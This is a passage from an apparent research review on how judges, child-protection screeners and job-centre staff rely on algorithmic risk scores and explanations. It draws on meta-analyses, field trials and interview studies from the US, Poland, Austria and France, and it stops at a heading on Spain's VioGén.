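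Both experiments used text from GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of more recent models and did not expect the newer text to change the results much. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so following them does less harm on average, but people also get less practice at catching the mistakes that remain.

### What the combined evidence shows

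Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. People who had an AI's output and an explanation were more accurate than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. They were only 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than people who had the output alone, so most of the benefit came from the output. If participants' scores in a typical experiment had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the explanation would add less than one percentage point.

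Even the small gain is doubtful, because studies with a high risk of bias reported the largest benefits. Without those studies, the estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The effect was 0.11 for feature weights, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

Haag measured accuracy rather than reliance, so an average effect near zero could mean that explanations changed nothing or that they increased agreement with both right and wrong outputs. Experiments that score right and wrong outputs separately support the second interpretation. Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms Bansal and colleagues' finding on this point and adds one hopeful result on cited sources, which Haag's analysis did not cover.

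### Does an explanation have to make the answer checkable?

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the experiments with Bansal, proposed a single reason for this record. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), they argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. How faithfully an explanation describes the system's reasoning matters much less for a single decision. A path through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit some other way, because anyone can see whether the path crosses a wall.

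Their demanding standard for success is that people with the AI must do better than either people alone or the AI alone. They sorted 29 earlier tests by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's output.

| | Beat both | Did not beat both |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | 0 |
| Explanation did not allow it | 3 | 21 |

The three apparent exceptions are weak evidence against the thesis, because in those tests people also outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. A more serious worry is that Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. Two of the tests asked people multiple-choice questions about long texts and supplied written reasons. Fok and Weld counted the reasons as verifiable in the test where people could interact with the AI, and as unverifiable in the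 other. That may be correct, since people can question an interactive system about a weak point, but a reader could not have drawn this distinction from the thesis alone.

The maze experiments are better evidence because they changed how easy the path was to check while keeping the task the same. They also show that verifiability is not enough. People could check the path on small mazes, but this did not help them because they could already solve those mazes easily. The written path could be checked in principle, but checking it took too much effort. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree and effort. Cited sources fit the same pattern, since they helped on average although most people never opened them.

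Some explanations help people reject a wrong answer without establishing the right one. Fok and Weld give the example of an explanation showing that an AI diagnosed lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that people agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, against 83.3 per cent when it was consistent. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped participants recognise wrong advice. Such explanations can work without full verification, but only when the AI's mistakes leave visible signs. They can still mislead people when a wrong answer comes with a plausible reason, as Mrs Hallam's flag would, or a right answer comes with a bad one.

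The thesis is therefore too strong if it means that only verification ever helps, but it has held up well as a prediction about which explanations are worth building. It also fits the experiment with Dutch police officers, in which short reasons that nobody could check had no clear effect on trust.

### Which public decisions allow checking

Whether an official can verify an output depends more on the task than on the design of the explanation. The table applies Fok and Weld's argument to some common public uses.

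| Output | What an official can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in a generated summary, linked to a page in the file | Whether the page supports the sentence | Whether the page is right, and what the summary leaves out |
| A flag for undeclared income, linked to payroll entries | Whether the entries match the employer's own account | Little, if the employer replies |
| A refusal under a fixed rule | Whether the facts meet the rule's conditions | Whether the rule itself is lawful |
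| A face match | Whether the two photographs look alike | Whether they show the same person |
| A forecast that someone will reoffend or a child will come to harm | Whether the inputs are correct | Whether the harm will happen |

Checking a document's source is the most promising case, but it often catches only some errors. In a maze, seeing that a path crosses a wall shows that the path is wrong, but not that no other path exists. Similarly, a caseworker can follow a link to check the second employer mentioned in Mrs Hallam's summary, but no link will show that the summary omitted the school's letter. To find an omission, the caseworker has to read the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

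Forecasts of future harm are hard to verify because the outcome depends partly on chance and on events that have not happened yet. Suppose a system gives ten families the same 20 per cent risk and two of the children later come to harm. The forecast may have been as good as anyone could make it, yet under a strict reading of appropriate reliance, the same decision would count as right for eight families and wrong for two. Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes for this reason. They would ask whether the official relied on the person or the AI, whichever was more likely to be right given what was known at the time.

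By that standard, an official using a forecast mainly needs to know how accurate it has been in similar cases, which is a matter of system transparency. Officials can also use what they know about the case. Fok and Weld note that experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snowy landscapes because it can err there. They argue that an explanation rarely adds to such knowledge, and only when it helps people verify the output. A list of the inputs behind a forecast helps them do this in part. For example, if a child-protection worker sees that a score rests partly on a violent partner living in the home, but knows that the partner moved out last week, the worker has found a wrong input and has a reason to depart from the score.

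## Field evidence from courts and child protection

Judges setting bail and child-protection workers choosing which families to visit often see a forecast, the kind of output that is hardest to verify. Researchers have studied both groups handling real cases, using randomised trials, and natural experiments in which a rule or software limit gave officials a score in some cases but not others. In most studies, officials often departed from the scores, and the scores changed fewer decisions than the tools' supporters had hoped. None of the studies varied whether officials saw an explanation or whether the affected person could appeal, so they provide only indirect evidence about transparency and contestability.

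### How scores reach judges and screeners

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides at a short hearing whether the person can go home before trial, and on what terms. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a signature bond, which lets people leave on a promise to return, and cash bail, which they must deposit first. The judge may receive the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Researchers built the PSA from past cases, according to the Access to Justice Lab, which evaluated it in the county. The PSA is a simple scoring formula, not a machine-learning system, and uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. A second fixed formula combines the scores with local policy to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

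The Minneapolis Fed describes four arrangements distinguished by the economist Alex Albright: a judge may decide with no algorithm, with a prediction alone, with a prediction and a recommendation, or under a rule that dictates the outcome. The studies below concern the second and third.

In child protection, a teacher, doctor or neighbour reports a concern to a hotline. Screeners then either "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or screen it out. Since August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has given its screeners a score from 1 to 20. The score comes from the Family Screening Tool, which was trained on past records to estimate risks to a child. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool currently estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. It covers reports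 that the county has discretion to investigate or dismiss.

### The problem of missing outcomes

To evaluate these decisions, researchers need to know what would have happened if the decision had been different. They can see whether a defendant released by a judge misses court, but not whether a detained defendant would have turned up. Similarly, in child protection, a county learns far more about the families it investigates than about those it screens out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

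A randomised trial can avoid part of this problem. Suppose a court gives the judge a score in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and withholds it in another 1,000. Let *N* be the unknown number of defendants in each group who would appear in court if released.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and missed court | 150 | 130 |
| Released and appeared | 600 | 620 |
| Detained, but would have appeared | *N* − 600 | *N* − 620 |
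| Mistakes in total | *N* − 450 | *N* − 490 |

Nobody can calculate either total, but random assignment makes *N* roughly equal in the two groups, so it cancels out. The score prevented 40 mistakes, whatever *N* is. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) develops this method in full. The method assumes that the score can affect a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision, so defendants must not know whether the judge saw one.

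### One judge in Dane County

Kosuke Imai, a political scientist and statistician at Harvard, and colleagues ran such a trial in Dane County. The table, calculated from Ben-Michael and colleagues' interim data, compares the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendations, including those the judge did not see.

| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
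| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation 75.5 per cent of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9 per cent of the time when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points, and it barely changed how often the judge imposed cash bail. An auditor who saw only the 75.5 per cent figure might overestimate how heavily the judge relied on the tool.

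It did not make the decisions significantly more accurate either. The researchers counted cash bail as correct if the person would have missed court or offended under a signature bond. By that measure, following every recommendation would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, for missed court dates and for violent crime, because the PSA recommended cash bail too often. The judge was right to reject many of the recommendations. A large language model deciding in the judge's place would also have done worse than the judge.

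An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect. It found some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. The trial covered only one judge, so it cannot show how judges in general respond.

### Recommendations and blame in Kentucky

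The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions statewide. Yet the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac concluded in a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. These findings can both be true because some people released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home anyway, and an early change may fade. Stevenson and Doleac also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations.

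Albright separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it. According to *Algorithmic Help* (2023), in the economic research newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, Kentucky judges already saw scores before June 2011. From that month they also received recommendations, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off. Albright could therefore compare decisions before and after the change, and above and below the cut-off.

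*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. If judges had previously granted lenient bail in 30 of 100 such cases, they would now do so in about 39 to 42. The paper's March 2024 version put the increase at 50 per cent.

Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for a lenient mistake when the system recommended leniency. A judge who releases someone later arrested for a violent crime can point out that the system recommended release. In the earlier model of blame, this reduces the blame for following a wrong output, so a judge can become more willing to follow the system without learning anything new about the defendant.

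The evidence fits this explanation but does not rule out others. Judges may treat a recommendation as a default that saves effort, or as a sign of what the state wants them to do. To isolate the effect of blame, researchers would have to vary how likely a mistake is to become public while keeping the recommendation the same. Albright is also more cautious in a more recent abstract, attributing the effect to a change in "the cost of certain decisions" without mentioning liability.

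Even if recommendations protect judges from blame, judges may not use that protection equally. An earlier paper by Albright on Kentucky, cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the gap in jailing between Black and white defendants grew after the state adopted the tool. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants. The difference in overrides looks like selective adherence, though judges may also have known something about the cases that was not in the records.

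### Which judges override well

Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing. In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell as a result, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), likewise finds no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

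Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. A judge might, for example, spare a 19-year-old a long sentence even though young people reoffend more often. A study that scored decisions only by reoffending would count that as a poor override, but the judge may have understood the forecast and considered youth a reason for mercy.

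Overrides can also be mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions in a US city with many judges. They used differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. When similar cases go to lenient and strict judges more or less by chance, the lenient judges release some people whom the strict ones would have detained, and the behaviour of those people suggests how other detained defendants would have behaved.

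Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and react less strongly to striking events. The journal version has the same main result as Angelova and colleagues' 2023 working paper.

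This seems to contradict the Dane County trial, where the judge's decisions were better than the algorithm's recommendations. But the tools and courts differed, and the trial's only judge could have been one of the minority who override well. A rule requiring judges to follow the algorithm would probably have improved most judges' decisions in the city and made decisions worse in Dane County. A court would have to test its tool with its own judges before adopting such a rule.

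Explanations might give the weaker judges limited help by showing which facts the score already includes. A judge who detains someone because of an old conviction that the formula has already counted is giving the conviction too much weight. Explanations would not supply the private information that good overrides depend on.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) finds across the wider literature that scoring tools have so far changed bail and sentencing decisions only a little, if at all. Judges are therefore unlikely to be deferring to scores wholesale, but this does not show that they reject the scores they should.

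### The Allegheny fault

In Allegheny County, a software fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so screeners saw the wrong scores for some families. For example, if a family had four earlier reports but the query returned none, the tool might show 8 instead of 14. Most errors were much smaller.

Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores that screeners saw between August 2016 and December 2017 with the scores the model should have shown. Screeners saw neither the reasons for a score nor its inputs, but they knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records on the family, which still held the correct history. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the tool.

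Screeners treated families with similar displayed scores differently, so they were not simply following the tool. The table shows approximate figures from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* for reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15.

| | Displayed score too low | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners sent an investigator | Almost 60% | About 30% |
| Investigated families that the county then offered services | More than 50% | 15% |

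Screeners investigated families whose scores were too low about twice as often, and the investigators' findings suggest that the screeners had good reason to. These figures are evidence against the claim that officials who see a score always stop thinking for themselves.

These results do not show that screeners recognised the scores as wrong. The 2022 re-analysis, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, points out that the fault did not affect families at random. Some families whose scores were too low may have been in more serious trouble than others with the same correct score, and the caller may have made that obvious. The re-analysis compared reports with similar correct scores and allowed for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds that screeners would investigate were still about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. Whether or not they recognised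 the errors, screeners used evidence beyond the score in the cases where the score was least helpful.

Screeners may have resisted falsely high scores less well. The tool placed a "mandatory" flag on reports with the highest predicted risk of removal, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss one. In the first analysis, they investigated 66 per cent of all flagged reports but only 57 per cent of those with a mistaken flag, which suggests that they caught some of the mistakes. But the re-analysis found only 41 mistaken flags, and with so few, the margin of error on a figure of 57 per cent is about 15 points.

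The re-analysis also found signs that a mistaken flag made an investigation more likely, although investigators were less likely to find that these families needed services. Neither result was statistically significant by the researchers' threshold. A slight automation bias would be unsurprising, because overriding a flag took extra effort and a screener who dismissed one might later be held responsible if the child was injured.

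The screeners took the tool into account, but still departed from its score when other evidence conflicted with it. After the tool was introduced, they investigated 77 per cent of the reports that the model rated as worth flagging, up from 65 per cent, and 49 per cent of the others, down from 61 per cent.

The effect of an explanation is less clear. A line reading "earlier reports: 0" beside the score could have exposed the fault, because a screener could compare it with the family's record. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest this possibility, but also that screeners might have trusted the explanation and stopped opening the records. The explanation would then have made the error more convincing. The fault shows the value of access to independent evidence, but not whether explanations lead screeners to use that evidence more or less.

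The first version of the tool produced these scores, and the county replaced it in December 2018 with a model that had a different target, data and display, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Screeners trained since then may never have worked without a score, and nobody knows whether they would resist a similar fault as well as the earlier screeners did.

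### Overrides and racial disparities

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied whether Allegheny's screeners also corrected for racial disparities in the tool's scores. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Cheng and colleagues found that decisions based on the score alone would have been racially biased and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding the tool.

In De-Arteaga and colleagues' re-analysis, screeners using the tool investigated 62 per cent of reports involving Black children and 53 per cent of the others, a gap of 9 points. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 per cent, a gap of 15 points.

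Before the county had the tool, the gap was also 9 points. By this measure, screeners kept the tool from widening the existing gap but did not use it to narrow that gap. They did not seem to follow scores more readily for one group than another. The gap was smaller than the tool alone would have produced because screeners also weighed other evidence. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a later study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which found that the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in screening, case openings and removals from home. The two studies used different methods, so the effect on the original gap remains in dispute.

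A smaller gap also does not prove that decisions are better. If one group of children faces more danger, equal rates of investigation could leave some of them unprotected. But if past records reflect heavier surveillance of Black families, even a 9-point gap may be too large. To decide between these readings, researchers need a measure of harm that does not depend on the agency's own choices.

### Trials that gave screeners a score

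*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; revised February 2026) reports a trial in a large Colorado county that used hospital records, which cover children whether or not the agency investigated their families. The trial randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have their cases decided with or without a score from a statistical model trained on about 500,000 earlier records. Teams of about five social workers heard the caller's report, could consult the score if it was available, and then discussed the case until they agreed.

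Access to the score reduced later hospital admissions for injuries by 21 per cent, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. If the score had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so this result on its own is suggestive. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also showed a small, statistically significant improvement.

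The teams achieved this while investigating high-scoring children about as often as they did without the tool. But the children they screened out with the tool later came to less harm than those they screened out without it, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. With the tool, their notes also more often mentioned custody, siblings and whether a problem was old or new. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's past, which left the teams more time to consider what had changed.

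The score seems to have changed decisions by directing staff's attention to other information, without making them agree with the score more often. An agency that measured reliance by the agreement rate would have missed this effect. Such reliance may even be appropriate when the score is a poor guide to action. For example, a child with a score of 20 may already have an open case, so another investigation would add little.

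The teams knew what kinds of data the score used but were not told why a particular score was high or low. No scored case came with such an explanation, so the trial cannot show whether explanations would have helped or hindered. Earlier drafts reported highly significant reductions in health disparities between groups. Grimon and Mills traced the significance to a software error, and the reductions are no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

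Staff elsewhere followed high scores more directly. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a score for 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The study found no evidence that it widened racial disparities. However, later reports are a weaker measure than injuries, because foster care also changes who might report a problem.

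In Douglas County, Colorado, machine-generated risk scores had very little effect on child welfare decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings that covered 207 reports, some of them with access to a score. Caseworkers dismissed mid-range scores as uninformative and never questioned a score that matched their own view. When a score surprised them, they usually explained it away. The researchers found only two decisions that a high score had changed.

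These caseworkers had little idea of how the tool worked, and some admitted that they had not read the training materials. They guessed that it gave too much weight to alcohol abuse, or that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, although this tool did not use criminal records. A list of the tool's inputs would have corrected the second guess. Without an explanation of each score, the caseworkers supplied their own, which tended to support what they had already decided. But they were right that the score did not take the latest report into account, so they may have been right to dismiss some scores.

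When teams saw the score may help explain why two similar tools had such different effects. Douglas County's teams were supposed to reach a view before opening the score, whereas the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial saw it before their main discussion. Deciding first makes people less likely to be swayed by a bad score, but it also gives them a position to defend. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the order within one agency. The Douglas transcripts also date from soon after the tool was introduced, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

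A score's initial effect may not last. In a western US county, a technical limit let screening teams see scores only in the morning. Haim and Vaithianathan used this to study about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. When teams could see scores, they investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more families to a less intrusive form of assessment. The effects were modest, did not extend to high-risk reports and faded over time. Vaithianathan's research centre built the tools used in both Colorado trials, so evaluations by researchers unconnected to the developers would be a useful check.

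### Scrutiny without appeal

The closest field evidence on how challenge affects reliance on algorithms comes from judicial elections. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

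The missing outcomes may explain why this scrutiny did not improve decisions. Voters can learn that someone a judge released has committed a crime, but not that someone in jail would have committed none if released. A judge who wants to avoid criticism therefore has a reason to follow even a doubtful recommendation to detain. An appeal by the detained person would counter that incentive by drawing attention to a mistaken detention, which voters cannot otherwise see.

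The table lists what each study compared and how far that bears on transparency or appeal.

| Field study | What differed between cases | Bearing on transparency or appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County | Whether the judge saw the PSA | None directly; the design kept defendants from knowing |
| Kentucky recommendations | Whether a recommendation came with the score | Indirect, through the judge's exposure to blame |
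| Virginia sentencing | Whether judges had risk scores | None directly |
| Bail overrides in a US city | Which judge heard the case | None directly |
| Judicial elections | How soon the judge faced voters | Public scrutiny, but no appeal |
| Allegheny fault | Whether the displayed score was correct | Indirect; screeners had the records but no explanation |
| Child-protection trials and the morning scores | Whether staff could see a score | None directly |

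In child protection, the prospect of review can also encourage staff to follow high scores, whether or not the scores are right. One Douglas County team worried that, "because of the score", a supervisor might reverse its decision to dismiss a report.

Few people outside the agency can challenge a decision to dismiss a report. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, families often never learned that someone had reported them if the teams screened out the report.

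## Interviews and override records from public agencies

Agencies' records show how often staff depart from an output, and interviews can bring out their reasons. The Douglas County team worried about a supervisor's reaction to a high score, but researchers learned this only from a transcript. A count of decisions would not distinguish that team from others that followed the tool. Staff in Poland and Spain rarely departed from outputs. In Poland, even those who thought poorly of the system seldom overrode it, and workloads and supervision explain much of their reluctance.

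| System | Output | Who can depart from it | Period of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland's profiling of unemployed people | One of three profiles, from a fixed points formula | Job-centre counsellors | May 2014 to June 2019 |
| Austria's job-centre algorithm (AMAS) | One of three groups, from a statistical model of job prospects | Employment advisers | Tested from late 2018, stopped in 2020 |
| Spain's VioGén | A woman's risk of further violence from a partner or former partner, from a weighted checklist | Police officers | Since 2007 |
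| Catalonia's RisCanvi | A prisoner's risk of reoffending and other harms, from a scored checklist | Prison staff | Since 2009 |

### Reasons required only for disagreement

Poland's labour ministry introduced profiling to control what help about 340 local job centres offered each unemployed person. A counsellor filled in a questionnaire, and a formula scored the answers and assigned the person a profile. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. Those in profile III, whom the formula rated furthest from work, could get very little.

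Counsellors could accept the profile or change it. The ministry's regulation of May 2014, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego*, required job centres to record the data and result for every profile, but counsellors had to write a justification only when they changed one. According to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, early statistics suggested that counsellors changed the profile in just under 1 in 100 cases. In a later count, the share was below 4 per cent.

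In the earlier model of blame, this rule increases the penalty for overriding a correct output but not for following a wrong one, so a counsellor has to be surer of a mistake before changing a profile. Counsellors also have to do the extra writing when an override is justified, so the rule deters overrides more than the model suggests.

AlgorithmWatch reports that counsellors also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why staff who criticised the algorithm still hesitated to overrule it. They point to ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, managers and working conditions. The ministry could see changed profiles centrally, and in 2014 it compiled a report on the reasons for the changes.

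According to *How Context Matters* (2025), another study of the Polish system, earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on automation. Training counsellors to recognise automation bias will not help much if they have already noticed the mistake and are letting it stand to avoid an argument with their manager.

Requiring written reasons can be useful because a counsellor who has to explain a change may reconsider a hunch. Some overrides also rest on prejudice, as may have happened when Kentucky judges overrode risk ratings more often for Black defendants. An agency could keep the benefit of written reasons without rewarding agreement by asking for them in a random sample of all cases, including those where staff followed the output.

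### Four minutes for an interview

In 2014 each Polish counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry data showing that profiling interviews took an average of 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. Job centres were then profiling everyone already registered as well as new arrivals, but interviews were still short after they had finished, with 69 per cent taking four minutes at most in 2015.

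One understaffed office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each, or seven to just over eight hours in total. If changing a profile and writing the justification took five more minutes, changing one profile in ten would add at least half an hour to the day.

Counsellors saved time by skipping questions they thought they could already answer. A counsellor might infer from a record of refused job offers that a person did not want to work, although the person may have had good reasons for refusing or may have changed since. A hurried interview therefore makes the profile less reliable and leaves the counsellor less information for judging whether it is wrong.

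The durations come from the computer system that all job centres used, so they are better evidence of time pressure than a few staff members' recollections. They do not show that longer interviews would have led to more overrides, but comparing offices with light and heavy caseloads could test that.

### Changing the answers instead of the profile

An override rate counts only open disagreement with the final output. Polish counsellors also influenced the profile through the answers they entered, and the system recorded the result as agreement.

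The questionnaire offered 22 answers to a question about what made it hard for the person to take up work, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska how they dealt with a homeless person. Some ticked whatever seemed closest, such as "too much competition" when the lack of an address was putting employers off. Others asked more questions until they found a listed problem, such as poor health. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III, whatever the automated score.

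Suppose counsellors openly change 3 profiles in 100 and choose answers to reach a particular profile in another 15. The record would show 97 per cent agreement, although staff shaped the result in 18 cases. Nobody knows how many results staff shaped in Poland, so the low override rate can't establish how far the formula decided cases there.

A rule that requires staff to explain overrides may even encourage this kind of workaround, which needs no explanation and is harder for anyone else to detect. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no procedure for appealing the profile.

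The same caution applies to RisCanvi, a risk assessment system used in Catalan prisons. Staff fill in a checklist that covers a prisoner's record and matters of judgement, such as impulsiveness and attitudes to crime. The system then calculates risk levels, which staff can change. A psychologist who expects a prisoner to reoffend may give ratings that raise the calculated risk level, and would then have no reason to override it.

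Unemployed people could influence the answers too, once they knew the questions. The ministry had kept the scoring rules secret, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, obtained and published them after a court case. AlgorithmWatch reports that this helped people understand the system and, in some cases, manipulate it. According to *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020), some gave answers designed to put them in profile III so that the job centre would lose interest in them. Many people registered mainly for the free health insurance.

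Transparency can thus change how much people should rely on an output. If a formula depends on what people say about their own motivation, publishing the points for each answer makes it harder to tell honest answers from strategic ones. This is a reason to base scores on facts that an official can verify, but a poor reason for secrecy in a system like Poland's, because the people who couldn't notice a mistake were those who had answered honestly.

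### Guessing at a hidden score

Staff who are not told how a score is calculated tend to form their own theories of how it works. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed child-protection workers in Allegheny County for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Some screeners, who were not shown the reasons for a score, tried to learn how the tool behaved by guessing a family's score before opening it and comparing the two.

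This practice can teach a screener to predict the tool but not when to trust it. Someone who correctly guesses 18 has learned how the tool scores a long family history, but not whether the child is in danger. In the apartment-price experiments, there was a similar gap between people's ability to predict a model and their ability to correct it.

The screeners also knew that the tool predicted removal from home, whereas they were more concerned with whether the child was safe now. They used what they knew about the family to decide how much weight to give the score. This helps explain the field evidence that screeners departed from scores that conflicted with other information.

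Screeners also described pressure from within the agency over how they used the tool. A manager who tracks how often each screener disagrees with the score, but not how those cases turn out, gives staff a reason to agree with it. The records could be more useful if the manager also checked a sample of the reports that screeners dismissed in line with a low score, since this would help reveal mistakes in following the score as well as in overriding it.

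*The stealth legitimization of a controversial policy tool* (Delpierre, Demazière and El Fatihi, 2024) describes how advisers at France's public employment service first received only a score and later also received the variables behind it. One former adviser thought the variables helped in interpreting the score. An executive hoped they would also make advisers "come on board more easily".

An agency that aims for acceptance may judge an explanation successful even if it only persuades people, as explanations did in most of the experiments described earlier. To find out whether its reasons did more than persuade, the French agency would have to count how often advisers rejected wrong scores before and after the change.

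Advisers in France also differed in how they used the tool. Some ignored it and entered the data afterwards, some used it to check their own diagnosis, and others left most of the diagnosis to it. Older advisers with public-employee status were more reluctant to use it than younger colleagues, whose nine days of initial training concentrated on the computer systems. This fits the prediction that staff who have never worked without a system will depend on it most. But the older advisers may also have had less to fear from disagreeing with the tool, because their jobs were more secure.

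### Similar software, different organisations

Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021), in *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations*, compared how police in Berlin and Amsterdam used software that forecast where crimes were likely. In Berlin the software strengthened hierarchical control over officers, a pattern the researchers call an "algorithmic cage". In Amsterdam it left more room for professional judgement, which they call an "algorithmic colleague".

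The comparison suggests that an organisation's habits influence reliance at least as much as the technology does. But it covers only two police forces, so it cannot separate the effect of those habits from the effects of differences in law, training or the programs themselves.

Poland provides a tighter comparison because every job centre used the same software under the same law. Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed* describes three ways clerks used it. Many treated the computer's profile as final, others treated it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. AlgorithmWatch attributes much of this variation to the culture of the local office. Neither account measures how common each approach was, so a ministry could not use them to estimate how many people received a profile that no one had really considered.

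### Authority on paper in Austria

Austria's employment service, the AMS, wanted to direct more of its support to the people it could most readily help into work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) explains that the agency's model sorted people into those with a high chance of finding a job within half a year, those with a poor outlook over the next two years, and a middle group of everyone else. A person's group affected what support they would be offered.

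The country's data protection authority ruled against the system in August 2020. The AMS had to delete the data, and the project never resumed. On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court nevertheless found that the system complied with the GDPR. According to Eurofound's *Austrian court BVwG rules Public Employment Service AMS algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025), the court confirmed that advisers had kept full authority over decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* adds that advisers were trained to assess job prospects independently, could correct the system's values and always held a personal interview before making their assessment.

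These arrangements are sensible because the interview can give advisers their own view to compare with the category. But the findings concern what advisers were able and authorised to do. Polish counsellors also had the final say, but they changed fewer than 4 per cent of profiles. Critics of the Austrian system had warned of similar conditions, with counselling sessions that usually lasted 15 minutes and strong pressure to justify contradicting the computer.

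Advisers would also have needed to know when the model was likely to be wrong. In *AMS Algorithm on trial* (2020), Allhutter, Fischer and Mager called for specific training in using algorithms and full transparency about their effects, because administrative data give only a simplified view of a person's prospects. The AMS had published two of a claimed 96 statistical models, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Austria’s employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*. The project ended before routine use, so nobody can observe whether the training and authority that persuaded the court would have led advisers to correct the model.

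### What VioGén's acceptance rate leaves open

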